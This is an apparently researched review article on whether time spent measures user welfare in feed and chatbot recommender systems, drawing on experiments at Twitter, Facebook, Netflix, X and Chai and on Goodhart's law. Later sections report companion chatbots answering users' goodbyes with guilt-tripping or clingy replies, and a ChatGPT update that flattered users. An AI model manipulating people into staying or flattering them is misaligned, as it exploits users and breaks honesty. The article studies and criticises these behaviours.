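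Zou and colleagues surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. The researchers described situations to them, such as watching a video at high speed or clicking on a product without buying it, instead of asking whether they had felt "tolerance". Nearly everyone recognised hesitation, and many described tolerance as a recurring waste of time that left them frustrated and less trusting of the recommendations.

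Those answers rely on people's memories of small annoyances, so the researchers also examined records from shopping and short-video platforms. Users who showed more signs of tolerance were less active. Tolerance may have led them to use the platforms less, but people who are already losing interest in an app may also watch more half-heartedly.

An A/B test on a video platform with millions of users gives stronger evidence. Engineers trained the recommender system to treat signs that a user was only tolerating an item as weak evidence for or against it, rather than as ordinary interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. A company can therefore bring back more users by giving less weight to some of the time they spend, at least on a platform like this one. But Zou and colleagues acknowledge that some people return out of habit.

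## Does ranking for engagement show people what they prefer on reflection?

Ranking for engagement does not reliably show people what they prefer on reflection. In a 2023 audit of Twitter (now X), users rated the posts that its ranking system chose for them slightly higher than the newest posts from accounts they followed, but they gave lower ratings to the political posts it chose. Other researchers have changed the ranking on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, X and Netflix, and in some of those experiments engagement rose and users' interests were better served.

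### Two feeds for the same person

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter's ranking model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then went through the roughly 20 tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one, whether it was political, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel.

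Comparing two feeds for the same person helps separate the effect of ranking from the person's own choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed, so any extra anger in the personalised feed comes from the ranking system.

The table shows how the personalised feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
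|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

To see how large the differences in the first row are, suppose "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and the standard deviation of the answers is 0.8. The political result is then equivalent to seven in every 100 political tweets changing from "yes" to "no", and the overall result to about five in every 100 tweets changing from "indifferent" to "yes". Since tweets did slightly better overall, the ranking system was probably good at choosing tweets that weren't about politics.

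The political tweets that engagement ranking chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side. They left readers feeling worse about the opposing party and slightly better about their own. Across all the tweets it chose, readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the personalised feed than with a chronological one. So a ranking system that increased time spent also selected political tweets that users said they wanted less. This is close to the divergence between time and welfare defined earlier. But the time gain comes from separate tests of the whole feed, and a rating of a tweet is only a rough guide to welfare.

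The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to consider every tweet, including many they would normally have scrolled past. And the ranking system had some influence on the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each participant, with the ten tweets that participant most wanted to see. If someone said "yes" to seven tweets, was indifferent to six and said "no" to seven, this feed contained the seven they wanted and three of the six they were indifferent to, picked at random.

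Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own party and about as much towards the opposing party. The feed did no better than Twitter's at improving how they felt about either party.

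Ranking by stated preference may therefore make a feed more pleasant and more one-sided. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side, which users might welcome. The researchers also tried breaking ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

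### Quick choices and slow ones

In the two-selves model, recommender systems go wrong by treating impulses as preferences. If this is right, they should serve people better when they learn from choices people have thought about. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) extends this argument to other algorithms, such as those that learn from radiologists' in-the-moment diagnoses.

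*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to prejudice. People's snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than their slow ones, and can lead to behaviour they don't consciously intend. Without noticing, a white user might scroll past a Black friend's holiday photos slightly faster than a white friend's. A system that learns from thousands of such moments will show the user fewer of the Black friend's posts.

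To test this, Agan and colleagues compared two of Facebook's recommender systems. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but take more care over whom to add as a friend from "People You May Know". The News Feed was biased against people outside the user's own group. It was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, for example, and less likely to show Muslims posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

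The two systems also differ in other ways, since one ranks posts by people the user already knows and the other suggests new contacts. The comparison therefore can't prove that the speed of the choice caused the difference. In 2025 the researchers registered online laboratory experiments to test the idea more directly, in an entry also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025).

If they are right, time spent is a particularly risky signal in an autoplaying feed, where viewing starts before the user has decided anything.

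Slower choices don't remove every kind of bias, however. Agan and colleagues found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that it increased how much people saw from their own political party. They suggest that people may avoid the other party deliberately. If so, a feed that follows users' considered choices would correct only the biases they reject.

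### What can a stated preference prove?

Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can know for certain what another person truly wants. They use "preferences" as shorthand for carefully considered choices, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

Economists have usually trusted behaviour more than survey answers, because people don't always act on what they say and may give the answer they think a researcher wants. The Twitter audit therefore can't establish that users' survey answers about the political tweets reflected their preferences better than the ranking did. But it does show that the two kinds of evidence conflict, which casts doubt on the claim that an engagement-ranked feed simply gives people what they would have picked for themselves.

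Ratings of single posts also don't account for the total time spent reading them. A woman may want to see each of 100 tweets and still regret spending an hour on them. If a company ranked her feed by those ratings, she could spend just as long on it as she did when it was ranked by engagement.

A more informative test would let people use each feed for a month and then choose which one to keep. They would know how each had affected their evenings and would have to live with their choice. Even then, some might choose the feed they found harder to put down.

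### Do the promoted posts match users' values?

Another approach is to ask people about their values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. A language model labelled posts by which of 19 values, such as caring or tradition, they expressed. The researchers compared each user's ranking of the values with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts the user followed, and with how strongly X's algorithm promoted posts expressing them.

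They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.30 for the accounts users followed, but −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the posts the algorithm picked from those accounts tended not to.

Replies may explain this. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was slightly negative among Democrats and slightly positive among Republicans. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it.

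Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and their results on replies rest on few cases. The overall mismatch came mainly from Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature, for example, may have good reasons to read about an oil company's plans.

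### Replacing the ranking with newest first

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment from 2020 that bears on whether people would be better off without engagement ranking. Academics and Meta employees randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to the usual ranked feed or to one that showed the newest posts first.

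People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). These figures imply that daily time was about 21% lower with the chronological feed, in line with Cunningham's figure for Facebook.

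Some of that time went to other apps. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. That came to nearly eight extra hours over the whole study, or about five minutes a day.

On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2% of the feed to about 1.8%. But it increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, and political posts by 15%. On Instagram, political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources also increased, while uncivil posts did not fall.

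None of this significantly changed how polarised people were, what they knew about politics or whether they voted. Three months may have been too short to see an effect. Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, which may have influenced what those friends posted and shared. Other researchers later disputed whether emergency changes Meta made to its ranking around the election had distorted the comparison.

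The fall in time spent doesn't show which feed people would prefer on reflection. A woman who sees the newest posts first may leave sooner because the feed tempts her less, or because her sister's engagement announcement is buried under 40 posts from a newspaper. A chronological feed has obvious faults, so it should be easy for a ranking system to improve on. But in the Twitter audit, users did not prefer the political posts that the system chose to those in the chronological feed.

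### Was X's feed maximising time?

If a feed's ranking already maximizes the time users spend, any change to it should reduce that time or leave it the same. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the ranking on three platforms at once. Time spent fell on two and rose on X.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 participants, who used Facebook, Reddit or X on desktop computers. A browser extension showed a control group their usual feeds and everyone else one of five alternatives. Two reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts likely to interest both. The fifth added news from credible sources.

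On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. But the posts chosen to interest both parties reduced time on X and had no clear effect on the other two platforms.

Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where it must give up business to do more good for society. There are at least three ways to explain what happened on X:

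- X may have been optimising for something else. If its formula still rewarded replies heavily, it may have promoted arguments that produced replies but drove some readers away.
- X may have been aiming for time and missed. An insulting post might hold people's attention during a short A/B test and put them off over several months.
- X may have tuned its feed for phones, where most people use social media. The extension measured only desktop use, so some of the extra minutes may also have replaced time on a phone.

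The experiment is good evidence that X's feed was not maximising these users' time on desktop computers, but much weaker evidence about what the company was trying to do.

The extra time on X doesn't show that people were better served either. Across all three platforms, people with the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.04 standard deviations), and their well-being did not change. The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because they showed unpleasant news or replaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

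The alternative feeds were mainly meant to narrow the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one, and they did so slightly, by 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's average rise in the United States.

Two other experiments on X also had mixed results. In a 2026 paper cited by Stray and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between X's ranked and chronological feeds. They found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, and no change in hostility between parties. In a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, ranking hostile political posts lower for ten days did reduce hostility between parties. Milli and colleagues add that it didn't reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

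### When engagement and users' interests agree

Netflix has a clearer case of a ranking change that seems to benefit both the company and its users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept an old version of the recommender system while the other received every improvement Netflix made.

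| Measure | Change with the improved system |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs up | +0.57% |

For someone who watches two hours a day, the extra viewing comes to about 27 seconds. The improved system recommended the biggest hits less often and moderately popular titles more often. Aridor and colleagues think the system had become better at predicting which subscribers would like a title that isn't a hit. An older system with little data on a Danish crime series might recommend a blockbuster to everyone, including people who would have preferred the series.

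But the share of titles that earned a thumbs up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. This may be because the better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their first choices. People could still be better off if watching the extra titles was better than whatever else they would have done.

All six authors worked at Netflix, but the experiment was very large and they also report the less flattering results. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about welfare is that a thumbs up shows only that someone liked a title, not that it was worth the time.

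Facebook has reported a case in which showing people less of what they watched raised engagement. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) models a feedback loop in which a user's tastes drift slightly towards whatever the system recommends, and the system then recommends more of it. In the simulations, a person with a mild initial liking for a rare kind of problematic content saw more and more of it.

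They then ran a test on a large video recommender system, in which they ranked videos that bordered on nudity lower for users who had been seeing a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and their overall engagement rose by 2%. The system had apparently been overestimating how much these videos would keep them engaged, perhaps because they stopped to look at each one but grew tired of a feed full of them.

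Bhagat and colleagues call this a positive effect on the user experience, but they report only exposure and engagement, not whether users were glad to see fewer of the videos. Their summary also omits the number of participants and the length of the test, so it is hard to tell whether the gain would have lasted.

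## How does time spent compare with other failed proxies?

Time spent has failed as a proxy in much the same ways as clicks, comments and star ratings, but its errors waste more of users' time. A click on a misleading headline wastes a few seconds. When an app wrongly counts half an hour of viewing as a success, the user has lost that half hour.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different problems, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

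*Regressional* failure happens because a high score is partly error. A cookery video might top a ranking because people watched it for 12 minutes on average. Some of those minutes came from people enjoying it, and others from people hunting for the list of ingredients or leaving the phone on the worktop. The video with the most minutes probably has more than its share of both. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. It describes this kind of failure as the easiest to correct, because a company that knows roughly how large its errors are can mark down high scores accordingly.

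*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range doesn't hold outside it. Somebody who watches for 40 minutes may well be enjoying the app more than somebody who watches for 20, but six hours of watching may not indicate more enjoyment than three. Possible reasons are that the company fitted a straight line to a curve, or that very long sessions have different causes, such as insomnia. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate, because the company has little data on extreme cases until its own ranking produces them.

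In *causal* failure, the measure rises with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. People who like an app tend to use it for longer, but adding autoplay can lengthen their sessions without making them like it more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a system trained to recognise good answers may learn to reward length, and the chatbot's answers will then get longer without getting better.

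*Adversarial* failure involves other people with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, a video site that pays creators by the minute watched gives a cook a reason to stretch a two-minute recipe video to ten minutes.

Several of these failures can happen at once. If an app adds autoplay, sessions lengthen for reasons unrelated to enjoyment, some become extremely long, and creators start making videos that people are happy to leave running.

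### How much of a high score is real?

Regressional failure has a simple formula. Let *U* be an item's utility to the user, *E* the error, and *M* = *U* + *E* the score that the company measures. Suppose that *U* and *E* are independent, that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that both average zero, so a positive score means better than average. The expected utility of an item with score *m* is then:

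expected utility = *m* × var(*U*) / (var(*U*) + var(*E*))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If utility has a standard deviation of 3 and the error has a standard deviation of 4, the variances are 9 and 16, and the multiplier is 9/25, or 0.36. An item that scores 10 is worth 3.6 on average, and an item that scores 20 is worth 7.2. A company that takes the scores literally will greatly overestimate the value of both items, but it should still choose the one that scores 20.

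This reassuring result depends on how the error is distributed. Some quantities are *heavy-tailed*, which means extreme values turn up much more often than in a normal distribution. Suppose an app has 10,000 videos, of which half are worth 1 point to users and half are worth nothing. The scores are perfectly accurate except for ten videos, five of each kind, that people often fall asleep to. Their phones keep playing all night, which adds 100 points to each of these videos' scores.

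| Videos the app shows | Average value |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.5 |
| The 5,000 with the highest scores | 0.999 |
| The ten with the highest scores | 0.5 |

Moderately selecting for high scores nearly doubles the value of what people see, but selecting only extremely high scores removes the whole gain, because only an error can produce a score that high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this. When utility has an upper limit and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, average utility first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply to the level it would have with no selection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the same outcome for language models trained to maximize a flawed measure of quality.

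El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective a company can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top 49% of items can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. By the same formula, an app that shows the best ten of 500 candidates, or the top 2%, would need a correlation of about 0.9998, which is far higher than any measure of human satisfaction achieves.

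The limits don't apply if utility has a heavier tail than the error. When a few items are extremely valuable to the people who find them, a very high score probably means that the app has found one, and the measure works better the harder the company optimises it. Whether this happens in real apps depends on which tail is heavier, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call for studies of how common heavy-tailed errors are in practice.

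### A simulated user with a growing habit

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops between users and recommender systems produce heavy-tailed errors, and illustrate this with a simulation in which each item is a number and the user's natural taste is 0.2. After each item, the user says whether the next number should be higher or lower, and the recommender moves in that direction, in steps that shrink over time.

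The user's taste also drifts towards whatever the recommender has already shown:

current taste = (*a* × natural taste + sum of items seen) / (*a* + number of items seen)

The higher *a* is, the more of their natural taste users keep. After ten items, natural taste makes up five sixths of current taste if *a* is 50, and a third if *a* is 5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 recommenders that differed only in the size of their steps. For each one, they calculated how well it would satisfy a user with an *a* of 5 over 100 items, and how well it would do in a test that wrongly assumed an *a* of 50, as a company might if it underestimated how habit-forming its app was. The two results had a correlation of 0.8, so the test looked like a reasonable guide to the user's satisfaction.

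The best recommender for the real user scored 56,539. The one that did best in the test scored 61,099 in the test but only 986 with the real user, less than 2% of the best recommender's score.

The simulation's scoring helps explain why the gap is so large. An item that misses the user's current taste by 0.01 earns about 9,000 points, while one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect matches can decide the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a company can test thousands of designs with a measure that looks sound and still choose a terrible one.

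### When the errors themselves do harm

The first formula assumes that errors are unrelated to utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption, and for normal distributions the multiplier becomes:

(var(*U*) + cov(*U*, *E*)) / (var(*U*) + var(*E*) + 2 × cov(*U*, *E*))

The covariance, cov(*U*, *E*), is negative when the items worth least tend to have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi study cases in which utility varies more than the error, where the multiplier is always positive. If the error varies more, a strongly negative covariance can make the multiplier negative. The highest-scoring items are then worse than average, so the company would do better to pick at random.

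### Clicks, comments and stars

Companies have usually dealt with a failed measure by moving to another one. The table sets out five cases.

| Measure | What the company wanted | How they came apart | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on YouTube | Videos people enjoy | Misleading thumbnails | Ranked by watch time |
| Clicks and likes on Facebook | Posts people find interesting | Clickbait | Promoted professional news |
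| Comments, shares and reactions on Facebook | Contact between friends and family | Divisive posts drew the most replies | Cut some of the weights |
| Star ratings on Chai, a chatbot app | Replies people like | Nearly every rating was the top one | Tried learning from behaviour |
| Watch time on YouTube | Satisfied viewers | Some creators made longer videos | Added surveys and other signals |

*Clickbait* is a headline or thumbnail that gets clicks by promising more than the item delivers. A click records what people expected before they saw the item, so clickbait can succeed even if everybody who opens it is disappointed. Measuring time spent fixes this fault, because disappointed people leave. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes how Facebook favoured likes and clicks in the early 2010s, then promoted posts from professional news outlets to counteract the flood of clickbait that followed.

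By late 2017, people were engaging with Facebook less. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company drew up a plan that December to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The metric gave points for actions such as likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took account of how close the people involved were. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook had already begun to count an emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that it showed a stronger emotional response.

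Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful and used the answers to adjust these weights, according to KVIA, a US television station. Respondents said that whom they interacted with mattered more than whether they commented or shared.

But the surveys described how people interacted before Facebook rewarded particular interactions. Once it did, publishers changed what they posted. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive content was going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while the company's articles on animals and self-care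 struggled to find readers.

Political parties adapted too. Facebook's researchers wrote in 2019 that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had told them the change pushed the parties towards more negative messages, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. This resembles the cobra story, because the company rewarded lively conversation and people found that the easiest way to produce it was to provoke an argument.

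Facebook replied that it made the change to improve people's experience and attributed partisan divisions to history (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The outside evidence doesn't show how much of the anger came from the new ranking. About 14 months after the change, NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well and that the angry emoji was the leading reaction on many pages. Nieman Lab noted that such content might have become more popular even without the change.

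After the internal warnings, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed in April 2020 that Facebook remove a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. She wrote in a memo, quoted in a copy of the Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database, that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the formula Facebook had introduced to encourage worthwhile conversations, so if her account is right, the formula had become a reason not to improve them.

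In 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. It also eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that this had no effect on engagement, so at least some of the harm done by the earlier ranking had not benefited the company.

Star ratings are a more direct measure than time spent, since they record what people say they think. But on Chai, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, 84.3% of ratings were four stars out of four. Two rated replies picked at random have a 72% chance of having the same rating, so the ratings are little help in telling which reply was better. Ratings are also scarce, because Chai asks for them on only 5% of replies.

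### How creators adapt to watch time

Some creators made their videos longer when YouTube began ranking by watch time. Suppose two cooks publish the same recipe. The first cook's video lasts two minutes, and viewers watch 90% of it, or 1.8 minutes. The second cook adds a long story about her grandmother and leaves the oven temperature until the end. Her video lasts ten minutes, and viewers watch 60% of it, or six minutes. A system that ranks by watch time puts the longer video first, although most viewers would have preferred the shorter one.

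The first cook now has a reason to pad his videos, even if he dislikes doing it. Peretti described a similar position at BuzzFeed, where staff felt pressure to make bad content because that was what spread on Facebook. Once enough creators pad their videos, viewers have fewer concise ones to choose from. An A/B test will not detect this, because both groups choose from the same catalogue.

YouTube's focus on whole viewing sessions weakens the incentive to pad videos but doesn't remove it, because a padded video can still lengthen a session if viewers don't leave the site.

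### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

The developers of companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, face the same choice of measures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developers trained a system to make its chatbots more engaging. For each message from a user, a language model drafted four replies. A second, smaller model, called a *reward model*, scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring reply.

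The researchers trained three versions of the reward model on past conversations. One predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply, another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third combined the two predictions. The researchers tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot without a reward model.

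| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 100 of every 1,000 users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, these versions would raise that number to about 112, 125 and 130. The version that lengthened conversations the most increased retention less than the others. The version that avoided replies people rejected brought back about twice as many extra users, though it barely lengthened conversations. The margin of error on each retention estimate is about 4.5 percentage points, so the advantage over the first version is likely but not certain.

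Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on star ratings, and these models lengthened conversations by less than 10%. They were judged by conversation length, so the comparison favoured a model trained to predict whether people would keep talking. Neither length nor retention shows whether users were better off. The researchers assumed that people talk longer to chatbots they find captivating, which is the revealed-preference argument again.

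*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later study of chatbots, calls retention useful but says that it may not match what is really of interest. It therefore measures the average time spent by each visiting user, on the grounds that good conversations hold people for longer. The results from Chai suggest that this could be a worse proxy than retention.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examines Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft used to run. The people with the longest conversations tended to have fewer of them, and the people who came back most often had shorter ones. Long conversations may have worn people out, or Zo may have attracted some people who wanted one long chat and others who wanted a quick joke every day. Nobody assigned users to longer or shorter conversations, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

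### Chatbots that respond to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots. These farewells are a good place to look for a gap between time spent and what people want, because the user has told the app directly that she wants to stop.

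The researchers tested six companion apps by sending each one 200 farewells after a short chat. They judged 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something they would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. A language model wrote the users' messages, so the figures describe how the apps behaved with a simulated user.

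To test whether the replies worked, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 people to talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave immediately or keep talking.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
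| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave because it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while expected enjoyment didn't explain why participants stayed. Anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. In a sample of people who replied to a manipulative message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as they might answer a person who was upset.

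An extra minute does little harm by itself. The participants were also paid, and each had a single conversation with a chatbot they had not used before. The effect could be larger or smaller for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In another experiment, the manipulative replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company that judged these replies by minutes spent in a short A/B test could adopt them and lose users later.

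The audit doesn't show that any company trained its chatbots to do this. A language model that has learned from novels and film scripts may produce a dramatic farewell even if it was never rewarded for holding people's attention. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps even though its developers had published a method for lengthening conversations. Companies change their models often, so the rates from 2025 may no longer hold in late 2026.

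### Approval and return visits at OpenAI

General-purpose chatbots can go wrong by being optimized for users' approval instead of time spent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and soon withdrew it because it was too agreeable. OpenAI wrote that A/B tests had seemed to show that users liked the new version. If a man asks whether to put his savings into a café, he may well prefer an answer that praises the idea, and a test that records his reaction that evening will count the praise as an improvement. He may not discover that the advice was bad until the café closes a year later.

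OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that OpenAI did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that the product had worked. The same day, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

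This seems plausible, partly because somebody who uses ChatGPT to understand a blood test wants the answer quickly, so a shorter visit is usually better. OpenAI also said it hoped satisfied users would subscribe for the long term. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes of use as for ten hours, while each additional reply raises the company's computing costs.

But OpenAI replaced time with another behavioural measure. In an August 2025 post, it said that it paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to return to. People also return to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in the same post when it said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. The post describes the company's aims at the time and does not establish which measures its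 teams use to judge new versions in late 2026.

### Time is a cost as well as a signal

Time is the only measure in this comparison that requires users to give up something substantial, which is part of why it is informative. A like takes a fraction of a second, so people give likes freely, and a dishonest creator can buy thousands of them. Someone who spends an hour on a film could have spent it on something else, so the hour is usually better evidence than a like that she wanted to see the film.

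Overvaluing time is also more harmful than overvaluing a reaction, because users have already lost the minutes that an app wrongly counts as successes. When Facebook overvalued angry reactions, pressing the emoji did users no harm, and the damage came from the posts that Facebook then promoted.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a session contains good minutes, which are each worth 1 point more to the user than her best alternative, and wasted minutes, which each cost her *w* points. The app measures only the total. If the two kinds of minutes vary independently and follow normal distributions, with variances of 9 and 16, the multiplier works out as:

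(9 − 16 × *w*) / (9 + 16)

The table applies this to a session that is ten minutes longer than average.

| Cost of a wasted minute (*w*) | Expected change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.6 points |
| 0.5 | +0.4 points |
| 1 | −2.8 points |

The first row matches the earlier example, in which errors were harmless and a high score was still a good sign. In the last row the errors are just as large, but they harm the user, so she ends up worse off. The numbers are invented, and the result would be positive again if good minutes varied more than wasted ones. A company could do better by telling the two kinds of minutes apart, or by optimising less strongly for the total.

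## Can outsiders verify what a ranking system optimises?

Outsiders can test whether a ranking system responds to viewing time, but finding out whether the company is trying to maximise that time is much harder, because systems with different goals can produce the same feed.

### Two formulas that produce the same feed

Suppose one app scores videos mainly by how many minutes it expects a person to watch, and another mainly by how satisfied it expects her to be, from 0 to 10:

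time-weighted score = 3 × minutes + satisfaction

satisfaction-weighted score = minutes + 3 × satisfaction

| Video | Expected minutes | Expected satisfaction | Time-weighted score | Satisfaction-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 6 | 8 | 26 | 30 |
| Football highlights | 4 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Unboxing of a phone | 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Argument between strangers | 9 | 2 | 29 | 15 |
| Breathing exercise | 2 | 9 | 15 | 29 |

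An auditor who sees only the first three videos gets the same order from both apps, however often she repeats the test. The apps differ only in how they order the last two, where the video with more predicted minutes has lower predicted satisfaction. If she knew those predictions and saw the argument video ranked higher, she could work out that the app gives minutes more weight than satisfaction. But the predictions stay on the company's servers, so she can't rule out that the video ranks higher because the app wrongly predicts she will enjoy it.

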